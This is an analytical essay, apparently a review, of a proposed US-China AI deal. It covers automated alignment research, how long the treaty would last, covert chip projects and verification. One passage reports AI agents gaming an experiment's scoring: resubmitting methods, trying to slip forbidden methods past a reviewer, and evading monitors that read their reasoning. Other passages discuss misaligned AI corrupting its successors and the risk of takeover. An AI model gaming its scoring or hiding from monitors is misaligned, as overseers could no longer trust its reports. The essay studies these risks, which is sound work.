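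Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same failings. They plan further tests with newer models, so these results could go out of date quickly.

Both teams used Opus 4.8, so the model can't be the reason one set of agents did so much better than the other. The agents in Anthropic's experiment had a reliable score to work towards, because people had chosen and checked the benchmarks for them. When the team let agents work towards a single benchmark, the improvements did not carry over to others. The agents that wrote papers had to work out for themselves what would settle the research question, and they couldn't.

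This could keep the research multiplier low even if AI becomes very good at part of the job. Suppose that a computer can score half the work in every safety project and the other half needs human judgement. If AI did the first half instantly, the rest would still take people as long as before, so research would only double in speed. To reach the sixfold multiplier in the earlier example, AI would have to take over at least five-sixths of the work, including much of the kind that the agents in the second experiment did badly.

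More capable AI might manage that, which is the case for letting it advance before a pause. But the same progress could help capabilities research more. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each test was short and cheap. Harder faults may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, so researchers would need many long runs to see them. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. A deal could counter this by capping capabilities while AI agents worked on safety, whereas companies in a race could use the same agents to build the next model.

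### Using researchers that nobody trusts yet

If we want AI systems to solve alignment, we need a reason to trust their work, and alignment research is supposed to provide that reason. An AI with the wrong goals could corrupt its successors, as Ord fears, by producing research that only looks sound. An AI that meant no harm could also produce flawed research. According to Chen and colleagues, Bowkis and coauthors argued in 2026 that automated research is dangerous on tasks that people find hard to supervise, because flawed human judgement lets the AI's mistakes through.

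Plan A proposes using AI systems in stages and checking their work at each one. At first, people would treat the systems as possible enemies and rely on containment. Early research would aim only for an AI honest and cooperative enough to do alignment research without faking it. People would put vast numbers of these systems to work on the harder problem only after reaching that goal. The systems' eventual task would be to design AI that people can understand thoroughly, or even prove safe.

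Anthropic's results give the early stages some support. In one test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, while the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. So a weaker model can help to correct a somewhat stronger one, at least on faults that researchers already know how to measure. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on that same audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

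The agents also cheated occasionally. Monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods in the main experiment, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, but some tried to get a forbidden method past the reviewer. One wrote in its reasoning that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording enough. The monitors could read that plan because the agent reasoned in words, and a ban on hidden reasoning would preserve that ability. The 2.4% includes only the cheating the monitors caught. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring or select only its best results.

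Checking gets harder in the later stages, where the work is more conceptual and no benchmark can show whether it is right. AI reviewers might help, since in the experiment with unpublished papers they raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But they buried the worst problems among minor ones, and because both papers were bad, nobody could tell whether they would have recognized a good one. People would still have to understand the research well enough to approve it, and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had trouble understanding the more than a thousand pages that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for them.

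### When to stop scaling

The idea of scaling first and slowing down later is older than Plan A. In 2025, the safety researcher Joshua Clymer argued that a responsible AI developer should scale early and spend its safety resources preparing to use AI systems for safety work once they were good enough.

A rough draft of an alignment roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040* makes a similar recommendation. According to a *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a leading company should by default keep scaling until its AI is capable enough to take over both AI research and safety work. It should then pause and spend most of its lead on making that AI trustworthy. The later the company pauses, the more help it gets from AI, and the closer its test subjects are to the systems that matter. The distillation points out that this relies on the roadmap's unstated assumption that the risk of catastrophe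 before the pause is fairly low.

The roadmap also says the company should stop sooner if it can no longer control its systems or if its security is poor. If rivals advance mainly by stealing the leader's models and methods, the leader gives up little by slowing down early. Even when control still works, going further isn't always worthwhile, because human understanding may limit the research. Smarter AI would then produce results that went unused until somebody understood them.

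The roadmap is written for Plan C, in which a responsible company is only one to twelve months ahead of its competitors. It concedes that even then, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome. Such a company has too little time to spend six months studying a weak system. An international deal could give researchers years. The roadmap says that a project with a large lead can pause earlier and still have enough time at the higher capability level. Under a ten-year deal, the parties could spend three years on less capable systems, find out whether their safeguards worked, and still have seven years for research with more capable ones.

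In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one defender of Plan A wrote that if control fails before AI reaches top-expert level, the parties should pause at a lower level where control works. Researchers would then have weaker AI assistants and would probably need more years to do their work. The case for scaling quickly at the start is therefore weaker the longer the parties can expect the deal to last.

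## How long would the deal last?

The deal would end if the United States or China walked out, but it could also stop working while both countries still belonged to it. Plan A counts both outcomes in its estimate of about a 50% chance that the deal collapses or seriously declines within its first ten years. That figure is a judgement, because nobody has tried a deal like this, but the record of older treaties gives a rough check on it.

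### How a deal could end

A government could leave the deal by giving notice, but under the agreement that MIRI proposes, it would first have to spend 12 months helping to neutralize its AI chips. If it then raced for superintelligence, the remaining members could still act against it, as they could against a country that had never joined. These terms might deter a government that was merely tired of the rules, but one that had decided to race would have little reason to spend a year helping to neutralize its chips first.

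New leaders might not want the deal their predecessors made. If the US and China agreed in 2029, as they do in Plan A's scenario, Americans would elect presidents in 2032 and 2036, before superintelligence arrived. Xi would turn 87 in 2040. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, an essay broadly sympathetic to the plan, adds that popular support for a pause may fade.

The two powers might also disagree about how to apply the rules, and Plan A says little about how they would settle such a dispute. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results with AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban. The American president calls Xi, and they threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban on both sides. A critic of the AI Futures Project asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled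 Cuban Missile Crisis".

The same critic worries that a dispute unrelated to AI could end the deal. Each side could destroy the other's data centres, and nothing would limit that power to disputes about AI. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by triggering the destruction of both countries' chips. An unstable president might trigger it for no good reason. One of the plan's authors replied that they had deliberately left the structure loose and would welcome a better design. Scher and colleagues do give their agreement an executive council, but its first members would be the United States and China, so it could deadlock too.

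Gradual non-compliance would be harder to notice. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines an Indian company that publishes a paper on a dataset it used to make its AI smoother to use. India's regulator approves. Academics then notice that the model seems smarter, though the benchmarks don't show it, and that the paper leaves out too much for anyone to reproduce the work. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time it raises the matter, companies in Europe and the United States have probably copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic fight over a slightly better chatbot. A month later, tests suggest the method may make AI more inclined to scheme. The president now has to persuade other leaders that he would go to war over these test results. The commenter doubts that such rules could slow algorithmic progress by more than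 a factor of two.

The deal would end most dangerously if a member decided that it could win a race to superintelligence. MIRI expects that a state might dash for superintelligence if it thought the others could not stop it in time. The others would probably try to sabotage the project, but if they doubted that would work and still had chips of their own, they might join the race. Forethought points out that fear alone could be enough, because a government that suspected its rival of preparing to race would be tempted to go first.

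The threat of punishment may not prevent this. If the United States broke the deal, Plan A relies on China to destroy American data centres, knowing that it would lose its own in return. Forethought doubts that China would do it, because the economic loss would be certain and immediate, while the benefit would depend on China's leaders still believing that a fast intelligence explosion was too dangerous to risk.

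Better inspections would not remove these motives. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule, but can't give it a reason to keep the rule as technology, leaders and relative power change. Plan A would let China catch up, which Washington may find intolerable, but a deal that preserved America's lead would look to Beijing like containment. Even if they found terms that both could accept in 2029, those terms might suit only one of them by 2034.

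### What a 50% risk means

The simplest way to extend the estimate to other periods is to assume that the risk is the same every year. If the deal has a 50% chance of surviving ten years, the yearly risk *r* must satisfy

(1 − *r*)¹⁰ = 0.5,

which makes *r* about 6.7%, or roughly 7%. The chance of surviving any number of years follows from that:

| Years | Chance that the deal still works |
| --- | --- |
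| 5 | 71% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 3% |

Plan A needs about five years to reach top-expert-level AI and ten to reach superintelligence. On these figures, it would have a good chance of lasting until the pause and an even chance of lasting until the end. A halt that needed 50 years would almost certainly fail. A deal meant to last ten years would last about seven on average, while one meant to last 50 would last only about 14.

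The authors don't seem to think the risk is constant. Friedman gives their ten-year figure as roughly 48%. One author puts the risk in the first five years at 35 to 40%, with wide error bars, and thinks outright collapse and serious impairment contribute about equally. If the ten-year risk is 50%, the yearly risk would be 8 to 10% in the first five years and 4 to 5% in the next five.

The early years would plausibly be the riskiest, because the monitoring equipment would be new, inspectors would be learning their jobs, and companies would still hope to get the rules reversed. Later, technology might make cheating harder. In Plan A's scenario, AI lie detectors become reliable in 2037, and a state that refused to prove it was complying would need an excuse, according to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario. But the risk could rise with time, because each improvement in chips and methods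 would bring a defector closer to superintelligence, and leaders who had never lived through an AI crisis might take the danger less seriously.

Another reason to distrust the 3% figure is that we don't know in advance whether a particular deal will be sturdy. This uncertainty makes very long survival more likely than a constant risk implies. Suppose that half of all possible deals are fragile, with a 15% risk of failure each year, and half are sturdy, with a 2% risk. The chance of surviving ten years is then 51%, almost the same as before. But the chance of surviving 50 years is 18%, because the fragile deals fail early and most of those left are sturdy. These numbers are invented, but they show that two people could accept the ten-year estimate and still disagree by a factor of six about the chance that a halt lasts 50 years.

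### What earlier treaties suggest

Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, supports the case for moving quickly with two precedents, the START treaties on nuclear weapons and the nuclear deal with Iran. A wider set gives a more mixed picture:

| Agreement | Took effect | First serious failure | Years until then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 | North Korea withdrew in 2003 | 33 |
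| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | The US withdrew in 2002 | 30 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988 | The US withdrew in 2019 | 31 |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone | 1989 | None | 37 so far |
| START and New START | 1994 and 2011 | Russia suspended its participation in 2023 | 27 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016 | The US withdrew in 2018 | 2 |

Together these agreements ran for about 160 years and had five serious failures, or about 3% a year. At that rate, a deal would have a 27% chance of failing within ten years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol are less like an AI deal, since neither is mainly a bargain between two adversaries. Without them, the rate is about 4.4% a year and the ten-year risk is 37%. So the record looks somewhat better than the authors' 50%. But six famous agreements are a poor sample, and people tend to remember the ones that lasted.

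The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because it wanted to build missile defences that the treaty prohibited. It left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. It left the Iran nuclear deal when a new president rejected what his predecessor had agreed to. Good verification did not prevent that withdrawal, since inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits.

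New START declined in stages. The United States and Russia stopped inspecting each other's bases in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, though it said it would keep to the limits on warheads. The treaty expired in February 2026. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* cites START's collapse after thirty years as a reason not to stop AI altogether. This is a good argument against a plan that needs a deal to last fifty years, but a treaty that lasted about thirty is rather encouraging for a plan that needs ten.

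The Non-Proliferation Treaty is still in force after 56 years, and nearly every country belongs to it. It places its tightest limits on states that had no nuclear weapons and lets the five recognized nuclear powers keep theirs, whereas an AI deal would have to restrain the two strongest countries most. MIRI cites sanctions on North Korea and repeated sabotage against Iran as examples of how states can punish others that pursue forbidden weapons. North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty outlasted that test, but a single member building superintelligence might end an AI deal.

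The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows how an agreement can last. Every country joined. Richer members paid poorer ones to switch, and members restricted trade with states that stayed out. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of one banned chemical were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. But a factory that cheated could only save some money, and companies had substitutes for most of the banned chemicals. A state that cheated on an AI deal might hope to dominate the world, and it would have no substitute for superintelligence.

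Arms agreements of any kind are rare. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute this to the difficulty of monitoring in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but if they see too much, its rival learns how to attack it. When no arrangement satisfies both needs, the two sides keep arming, even though both would be better off with limits. Russian President Putin raised a similar objection in 2023, when he complained that the United States wanted to inspect bases that Ukraine had attacked, he claimed, with Western help.

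An AI deal would face the same problem on a larger scale. Friedman notes that each side would have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying. Plan A reduces the problem by making most research public, which leaves inspectors fewer secrets to steal. That doesn't help with military AI research, which neither government would publish. The parties would also have little time to work out a compromise, because Plan A's deal is supposed to exist by 2029. Negotiators spent nine years on START before signing it in 1991, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposal for a halt on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

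### Would a slower pace make it last longer?

A slow pace would strain people's patience. Sick people would wait longer for cures, companies would give up profits, and voters would see the deal's downsides every year while the catastrophe it prevented remained hypothetical. MIRI expects firms outside the agreement to undercut firms inside it, which would then lobby their governments. MIRI's proposal would offer members access to shared computing clusters for beneficial uses of AI, but a halt would still offer them less than a deal under which AI kept improving.

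A faster pace would bring members more benefits but also give them more to fight over. Alexander gives the example of the American economy growing by 150% a year and China's by 100%. The ratio of the American economy to China's would then increase about ninefold in ten years, and China would have a strong reason to leave the deal long before that. Plan A would therefore confine the fastest growth to special zones that all parties monitor, so the deal would have to govern much of the economy as well as AI. A breakdown would also be more dangerous if the parties had built far more chips by the time it happened.

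The pace also affects how often members have to agree. Under a halt, they would need one simple rule against training more capable AI. If they kept raising the ceiling, they would have to decide repeatedly whether a new system was safe enough, and each decision could start a dispute like the one over continual learning. In a discussion of the two plans, one supporter of a halt argued that this would make a halt much easier to achieve, and compared it to the restrictions on human cloning. The comparison is a little generous, because nobody expected cloning to provide a military advantage. Another critic thought that moving closer to dangerous AI could weaken the deal by crossing a natural line that everyone could recognize.

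One of Plan A's authors guesses that a halt would nonetheless be more likely to fail, because better AI could supply technology that stabilizes the deal. The author isn't confident of this, and thinks scaling as fast as an unrestrained race would damage the deal more than Plan A would. Reliable lie detectors, one such stabilizing technology, would arrive late if at all, but the quarrels over raising the ceiling would begin with the first increase. This suggests that the opening years of a deal, which the author also considers the riskiest, are a bad time for frequent or contentious increases.

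The same author has a better argument for scaling early, which doesn't depend on the deal lasting. If the deal collapsed after three years, researchers under Plan A would have spent those years using steadily better AI to work on alignment, whereas under a halt they would have had weaker AI to help them before the race resumed. The argument holds only if the parties can scale safely in the meantime. A mistake could cause a catastrophe while the deal was still in force, and the author concedes that this risk is higher under Plan A.

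### Dismantling the chip supply

Some supporters of a halt would rather make the deal's collapse less dangerous than try to prevent it. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposes that the parties destroy many of the world's AI chips, the factories that make them, the specialized machines in those factories, and the equipment used to build those machines. The parties would also disperse the engineers so that their knowledge was lost. The commenter estimates that rebuilding the chip supply and training cutting-edge AI again would take 10 to 20 years, even with maximum effort. Governments could use that time to revive the deal.

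The chip industry is a good target for such a plan because few firms can do the work. MIRI notes that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and that TSMC makes almost all the processors. Factories are also much easier to monitor than ideas, and the commenter trusts governments to count machines but not to judge whether a new training method is safe.

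One Plan A author replied that the proposal might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden stock of chips would matter more under it. A secret project with 100,000 chips would give little advantage in a world full of data centres, but it might be the most powerful AI project on Earth if everyone else had destroyed their chips. The author imagines a 2040 in which talks on restarting AI drag on without result. By then, the secret project has made its methods ten to a hundred times more efficient than in 2030 and is a few years from automating AI research.

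The commenter answered that AI chips mostly wear out after about five years of use, so the hidden stock would shrink unless the project could find new ones. The commenter added that spies would probably discover the project, and that countries that had blown up their own factories would be willing to bomb it. The commenter also argued that even a very capable AI would have few robots and data centres to take over, whereas in Plan A it would find plenty of both. Another participant objected that each country would still gain by cheating, however much it feared AI. The commenter replied that countries sometimes keep their commitments anyway.

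The two sides also argued about the financial cost of dismantling the industry. The commenter first guessed that it would be at most twice the loss from the stock market crash under Plan A. Others pointed out that a century's delay should worry investors far more than a ten-year delay, especially since Plan A allows a lot of growth in the meantime. The commenter then put the initial crash under Plan A at 30 to 50% of the crash from dismantling, which makes dismantling two to three times as costly. Either way, a government would have to accept the whole loss at the start, before it knew whether the deal could work.

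The Iran deal is a small test of the idea. Iran put about two thirds of its installed centrifuges into storage, which lengthened the time it would need to produce material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. It began to exceed the limits in 2019, after the United States left the deal, and within a few years the extra time was gone. Iran still had the machines and the people who knew how to build more. If the parties to an AI deal destroyed their chip factories, replacing them would take much longer, but the delay would protect the world only if governments used it to negotiate again.

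## Could a secret project catch up?

A government could also cheat without leaving the deal. It could hide some chips before the inspectors arrived and use them in a covert project to try to reach superintelligence while everyone else respected the ceiling. A slow pace of legal development would give this project more years to work, though a fast pace might give it more published research to copy from the legal companies.

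The number of chips would matter most, since the project would need them to train models and test new ideas. Better algorithms would let it do more with each chip, whether its own staff invented them or took them from public research. Stealing a model could help even more, because the model's weights hold the results of a training run too large for the project to do itself. The project would also need skilled people, and each additional researcher or technician might reveal its existence.

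One of Plan A's authors rejects any surveillance of AI researchers and accepts that published methods would reach cheaters. Plan A therefore depends heavily on keeping cheaters short of chips.

### How big would it be?

Plan A's authors and Alexander give five estimates about covert projects, which are easy to confuse:

| Estimate | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| 1.5% of existing chips | Chips that governments would fail to trace |
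| 0.5% of world compute | What a competent Chinese project could divert (median estimate) |
| About 30 times less compute | The most a project could have, compared with the leading companies before the deal |
| 10% | Chance that such a project reaches top-expert-level AI before 2040 without anyone finding it |
| 20% | Chance that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the parties' hand |

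The first three estimates concern the project's size. In Plan A's scenario, the world's AI chips at the start of 2029 are equal to about 200 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip). On that basis, governments would fail to trace the equivalent of 3 million (1.5%), and the median project would divert 1 million. In the branch where China cheats, its project has only about 500,000, according to an author's reply under the AI Futures Project's announcement. If that is a thirtieth of what a leading company had, the company had 15 million, or 7.5% of the world's stock, which is plausible. The second and third estimates therefore agree to within about a factor of two. The untraced 1.5% is larger, presumably because many of those chips would belong to small firms or no longer work. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander takes the worst case, in which a cheating China has hidden all of its untraced 1.5%,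 and reports that it would still need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

The two percentages are hard to reconcile for China. The research group Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and attributes 1.12 million to China, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). If inspectors found 98.5% of China's chips, they would miss about 17,000, but a median-sized project, with 0.5% of the world's chips, would need about 100,000. China would have to own a third of the world's chips for the missed 1.5% to be that large. A the median-sized project would therefore require China's share to grow about sixfold before the deal, inspectors to do worse in China than elsewhere, or a supply of chips that today's counts miss.

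The 10% estimate covers only a project that stays hidden until it reaches top-expert level, while the 20% estimate also covers one that other countries discover only once it is far enough along to make them abandon the ceiling. The 10% comes from the team's model. The 20% is one author's overall judgement, which has to allow for the model being wrong.

Another difference makes the 20% look rather high. The 10% seems to apply only once somebody has started a project, whereas the author who gives 20% says that governments may well not attempt one. If the chance of a serious attempt were one half, a 20% overall risk would mean that 40% of attempts overtook the deal or forced a response. That fits with a 10% chance of undetected success only if somebody eventually finds most of the dangerous projects, or if the author has serious doubts about the model behind the 10%.

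### Closing a thirtyfold gap

A project with a thirtieth of the compute can still catch up if its algorithms improve. Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *g* each year. The project can then match what the leading companies could do just before the deal after *t* years, where

*g*ᵗ = 30, so *t* = ln 30 ÷ ln *g*.

The result depends almost entirely on *g*:

| Yearly improvement in usable algorithms | Where the rate comes from | Years to close the gap |
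| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | Highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues collected | 1.5 |
| 3 times | Historical trend that MIRI uses, from a 2024 study | 3.1 |
| 2.5 times | Lowest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues collected | 3.7 |
| 1.6 times | A hidden project that improves its methods a hundredfold in ten years | 7.2 |
| 1.3 times | A hidden project that improves its methods tenfold in ten years | 13 |

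The first three rates describe an open field in which thousands of people work with enormous amounts of compute. The last two match the secret project that a Plan A author imagined when arguing against dismantling the chip industry. Nobody has measured how fast such a project would progress. If it worked alone and improved by a factor of 1.3 a year, it would take about four times as long to make the same progress as it would if it could use everything from a field improving threefold a year.

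The project's chips would also age. The commenter who wants to dismantle the industry thinks chips last about five years. If so, at the threefold rate the project could close the gap before its chips wore out. At 1.3 times a year, it would have to replace them all at least twice. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if governments tracked every new chip from the factory, nobody could add to a hidden stock after the deal began. Slow algorithmic progress and good tracking of new chips would therefore reinforce each other.

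If the project closed the gap, it would only reach the point where the leading companies were when the deal began. In Plan A's scenario, that is about a year before they would have built superintelligence.

### Why would one year's work take ten?

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, inspections are in place in 2030, and an unrestrained race would have produced superintelligence in 2031. Yet in the branch where China cheats, its secret project reaches top-expert-level AI only in about 2043 and superintelligence in 2044. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why a project would need more than ten years to do one year of work, especially when the legal companies were publishing nearly all their methods.

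One author replied that the project has far too little compute to catch up. It has 500,000 H100-equivalents, while there are 200 million worldwide, about half of which are used for AI research. The author added that under Plan A, legal AI is meant to improve mainly through more chips, so that fewer new methods reach cheaters.

The reply makes sense, because the "one year" is a year of work by companies with thirty times as many chips. If methods stood still, a project with a thirtieth of the chips would need 30 years to do as much computing. If its methods improved 1.3-fold each year, it could do the equivalent in about eight years, and if they improved threefold each year, in a little over three. The project would probably need longer than this, because the companies would also have added chips during that year and had increasing help from their own AI systems. A wait of over a decade is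 therefore believable if usable methods improve slowly, but still hard to defend if they improve at the historical rate.

The reader also wondered why the project would have to start from weaker AI when top-expert-level systems would be in everyday use by the mid-2030s. If it could use those systems for its research, it would be less limited by its staff. In another reply, the authors say this would be very hard to do undetected, because the data centres running these systems would monitor how people used them. That seems right as long as the monitors can tell secret AI research from the huge amount of ordinary technical work the same systems would be doing.

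### What could cheaters copy?

One Plan A author estimates how much progress cheaters could use under three levels of openness. Under total research transparency, which Plan A proposes, only models' weights and some data stay secret. Under filtered transparency, a group of auditors and researchers sees the code and algorithms but lives in isolation for a long period and sends out only agreed safety information. Under algorithmic security, the auditors send back almost nothing.

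| Level of openness | Algorithms and data that leak | Model weights that leak | All progress that cheaters could use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% |

The author's table labels the algorithm figures as the share "defended", but they must be the share that leaks, because the totals work only that way. The author assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and the other half from training compute, which a thief can obtain only by stealing weights. Under total transparency, the total is therefore half of 67% plus half of 10%, or 38.5%. It would also be odd if publishing everything protected 67% of algorithms while locking everything down protected only 14%.

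Even with everything public, the author expects a third of algorithmic progress to be useless to cheaters, probably because many methods help only at a large scale. A commenter under the announcement estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, openness would be much less dangerous than the table suggests.

These shares change how quickly a secret project could close the thirtyfold gap. Suppose, as a simplification, that the project does no useful research of its own and that legal algorithms improve threefold a year. If it obtained 67% of that progress (measured on a logarithmic scale), it would catch up in 4.6 years. With 47% it would take 6.6 years, and with 14% about 22. If the parties slowed legal progress to 1.3 times a year and still published everything, it would take about 19 years. Slowing the legal companies would therefore delay a secret project almost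 as much as the strictest secrecy would, and outside researchers could still check the companies' work.

This also means that legal progress carries some risk. Each published improvement makes the hidden chips more useful, and inspectors can't take it back if they later find that the cheaters were further ahead than they thought. Governments would find it hard to avoid this by allowing only safety research. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that some safety methods, such as training a model on people's judgements of its answers, also make models more capable.

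Stolen weights create a more sudden risk. With a stolen top-expert-level model, a covert project could skip years of work and use copies of the model to do its research. The estimated leakage of weights under total transparency is 10%, much lower than for algorithms, but a thief might need only one good model. A higher capability ceiling also increases the danger, since a halt at today's level would leave thieves with nothing much better than today's AI to steal. Scher and colleagues give a related reason for stopping early. If a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control how people use chips as well as how they train new models, which would require more invasive inspections.

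### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a deal into three tasks: preventing prohibited uses of monitored chips, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. They expect the first two to remain workable even if dangerous AI comes to need far fewer chips. In the worst case, inspectors could cut the power to a monitored building, and governments could halt chip production. But a smaller hidden facility is harder to find, because it looks more like an ordinary building, employs fewer people and leaves fewer records. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that enforcement would fail first at finding undeclared chips, although the eight proposals they compare focus more on monitored ones.

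Epoch AI has used public information to trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It knows less about where the chips are, and has identified facilities that house only 15% of the total. To reach Plan A's 98.5%, governments would have to account for over 90% of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch could not assign to a particular company. This may be possible, because governments would have customer records and legal powers that Epoch lacks. It would be much easier with the cooperation of the country whose chips they were looking for.

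Satellites are good at detecting large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that they can reliably detect sites down to about 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100s. At the same power per chip, the 500,000 chips in Plan A's cheating branch would draw about 500 megawatts, far too much to hide in one place. A government would have to split them among at least fifty sites to stay below the limit, and each site would add staff and suppliers who could expose the project.

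According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a data centre may still look like another industrial building in satellite images, which probably can't show whether it runs AI. Cooling equipment is a useful clue, and so is heat, because a working data centre may stay at nearly the same temperature all day. Governments could be using both satellite photos and thermal imaging to look for data centres within a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining the images with inspections of suspicious sites and with suppliers' records, since a data centre needs many specialized parts besides chips. A well-guarded, well-hidden site would still be hard to detect with these methods, and they will get less reliable as companies learn to spread one training run over many small clusters.

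Inspectors might also catch a secret project through its research. Under MIRI's halt, medium-sized training runs could use only approved methods. Finding a new method in one of them would be evidence that somebody had been doing forbidden research. Under Plan A, new methods would appear all the time, so finding one would be much weaker evidence.

Verification also gets harder as the legal industry grows. According to a commenter under the announcement, Plan A aims for 99.99% confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9% of compute. With 200 million H100-equivalents in the world, the remaining 0.1% is 200,000, two fifths as many as the covert project has in the cheating branch. With ten times as many chips, it would be 2 million. Scher and colleagues stress that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. The commenter adds that Plan A gives no comparable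 figure for how much forbidden research a cheater could disguise as permitted work inside the monitored data centres.

The authors expect detection to improve. One says that by 2040 in the scenario, people are very confident that no covert project exists, because they have lie detectors and tools that let each side check the other's AI without seeing its secrets. In a reply, another author puts the chance of such lie detectors at about two thirds if AI pauses at top-expert level, and says that little in the plan depends on them. But the confidence that no covert project exists seems to depend on them quite a lot. The first author still thinks other countries would very probably discover a project of that size without lie detectors, but is less sure.

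Governments could work on better detection before they agree on anything else. Bucknall and colleagues identify verification as a promising subject for joint research between rivals. They cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear weapons. They also warn that a partner could hide a back door in equipment that both sides build together. American inspectors couldn't rely on a camera that Beijing could secretly switch off, so each side would need to take the other's devices apart to check them.

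### When dangerous AI needs fewer chips

As algorithms improve, a secret project needs fewer chips and becomes harder to detect. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a task that needs 500,000 H100-equivalents when the deal begins would need only 10,000 after three and a half years, which is about the fewest that satellites can reliably detect. Six years later it would need about 16, the most that MIRI would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility. At 1.3 times a year, the first drop would take about 15 years and the second about 25 more. Scher and colleagues warn that if the trend continues, ordinary consumer computers will eventually be dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

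These smooth rates leave out breakthroughs. If someone published a method as useful as the transformer, which cut compute needs about sevenfold, a project improving at 1.3 times a year would close the thirtyfold gap in five and a half years instead of thirteen. One Plan A author thinks sudden improvements that work with little compute are rare. People have long thought about more brain-like designs without success, and this author sees no reason why Plan A would speed up the search. Several critics disagree. One thinks researchers will probably find an algorithm that can make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and wants governments to restrict the publication of AI research so that fewer people look for it and fewer hear about it. Those restrictions would also slow cheaters, but outside researchers would lose much of their ability to check what the companies were doing.

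Even if the algorithm were kept from the public, both governments would learn of it, because this critic's proposal would put Chinese officials and researchers inside American AI companies and Americans inside Chinese ones. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that either government could then run superintelligent systems without the other knowing. The deal would survive only if each government feared AI enough not to use the algorithm, even while suspecting that its rival was using it.

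## Should capabilities grow through more chips or better algorithms?

An efficient new algorithm could undo a deal because it would help anyone with chips, including cheaters. So governments have a reason to prefer progress from adding chips. But if the deal collapsed, the extra chips would still be there and would make the race that followed faster.

Two deals could therefore allow the same pace and carry different risks. Suppose a deal allows as much progress as a tenfold increase in training compute would normally bring. Companies could use ten times as many chips, or they could make their algorithms ten times as efficient on existing chips. Better algorithms could make a hidden project's own chips up to ten times as useful, while the project would gain nothing from new chips that inspectors were guarding. But if the deal collapsed, companies that had added chips would race with ten times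 the hardware. Better algorithms would also speed up a race, since the same chips could run more AI researchers, but those researchers would still be short of chips for their experiments.

### Why Plan A adds chips

Plan A grows capabilities mainly by adding chips. Inspectors can count, guard and if necessary destroy chips, but nobody can recall a published idea. Extra compute also lets developers use safer but less efficient methods, such as those that keep a model's reasoning readable.

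Companies could still improve their algorithms to some extent. A reader's comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes passages in which regulators steer companies towards improvements that don't spread easily. These include huge libraries of training tasks, software designed around particular chips, and methods that only work with a lot of compute. Publishing everything should also weaken the profit motive, because rivals could copy any discovery at once.

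That last mechanism looks weak. One critic points out that Google published the transformer, and researchers often want to publish for their reputations. According to another participant in the same discussion, a Plan A author conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation. Plan A does not aim to stop that progress completely, and one of its authors thinks that nobody could solve alignment without making some.

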